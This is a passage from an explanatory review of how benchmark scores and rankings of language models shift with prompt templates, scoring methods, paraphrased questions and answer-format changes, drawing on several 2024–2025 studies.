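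One study tested seven generative models with 12 templates on each of six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when answers were scored by comparing option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For the four models scored both ways, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Two older models also became much more stable when their written answers were judged, so the improvement does not depend on recent training.

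This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can create apparent sensitivity. But the templates changed only the instructions around each question. On SimpleQA, for example, one template added "Channel your inner detective" before the original question. The results therefore provide little evidence about sensitivity to paraphrases of the question itself.

Human graders checked 50 questions per benchmark and still found that the model's correctness depended on the template for 27% of them. For the other 73%, the model was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. Agreement was higher on SimpleQA (88%), but the model tested there, GPT-4.1-mini, gets most of those questions wrong, and being wrong with every template counts as agreement.

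A similar problem affects BERT's scores, since incomplete gold lists exaggerate the differences between templates. More lenient scoring would count "dogs" as correct when the gold answer is "dog", but it would still count "trees" as wrong for the category of cars. ParaRel's consistency score compares a model's answers with each other, so a more complete gold list would not change the score of a model that answers "Intel" to one paraphrase and "Microsoft" to another.

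### Do rankings hold when the questions change?

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks, keeping the options in the same order. On average, a model's answer varied with the wording for 15% to 30% of the questions.

Paraphrasing hardly changed the models' rankings. On every benchmark, Kendall's τ between the rankings on the original and paraphrased wording was above 0.9, which means that at least 95% of model pairs kept their order if there are no ties. Part of the reason is that most pairs are too far apart for paraphrasing to reverse their order, since the models' average accuracy ranges from 24% to 87%.

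Most scores fell, however. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse with paraphrases and one did better. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the original questions in training, but the link between the drop in scores and a benchmark's age was not statistically significant. Some paraphrases may also be less clear than the originals, since nobody checked them by hand.

Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), while among smaller models they tended to be less consistent (−0.51). Six of the smaller models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they were probably consistent only because they chose the same option number every time.

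Changes to the format can affect rankings more than paraphrases do. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that reordering the answer options or changing how the scorer selects an answer moved models by up to eight places.
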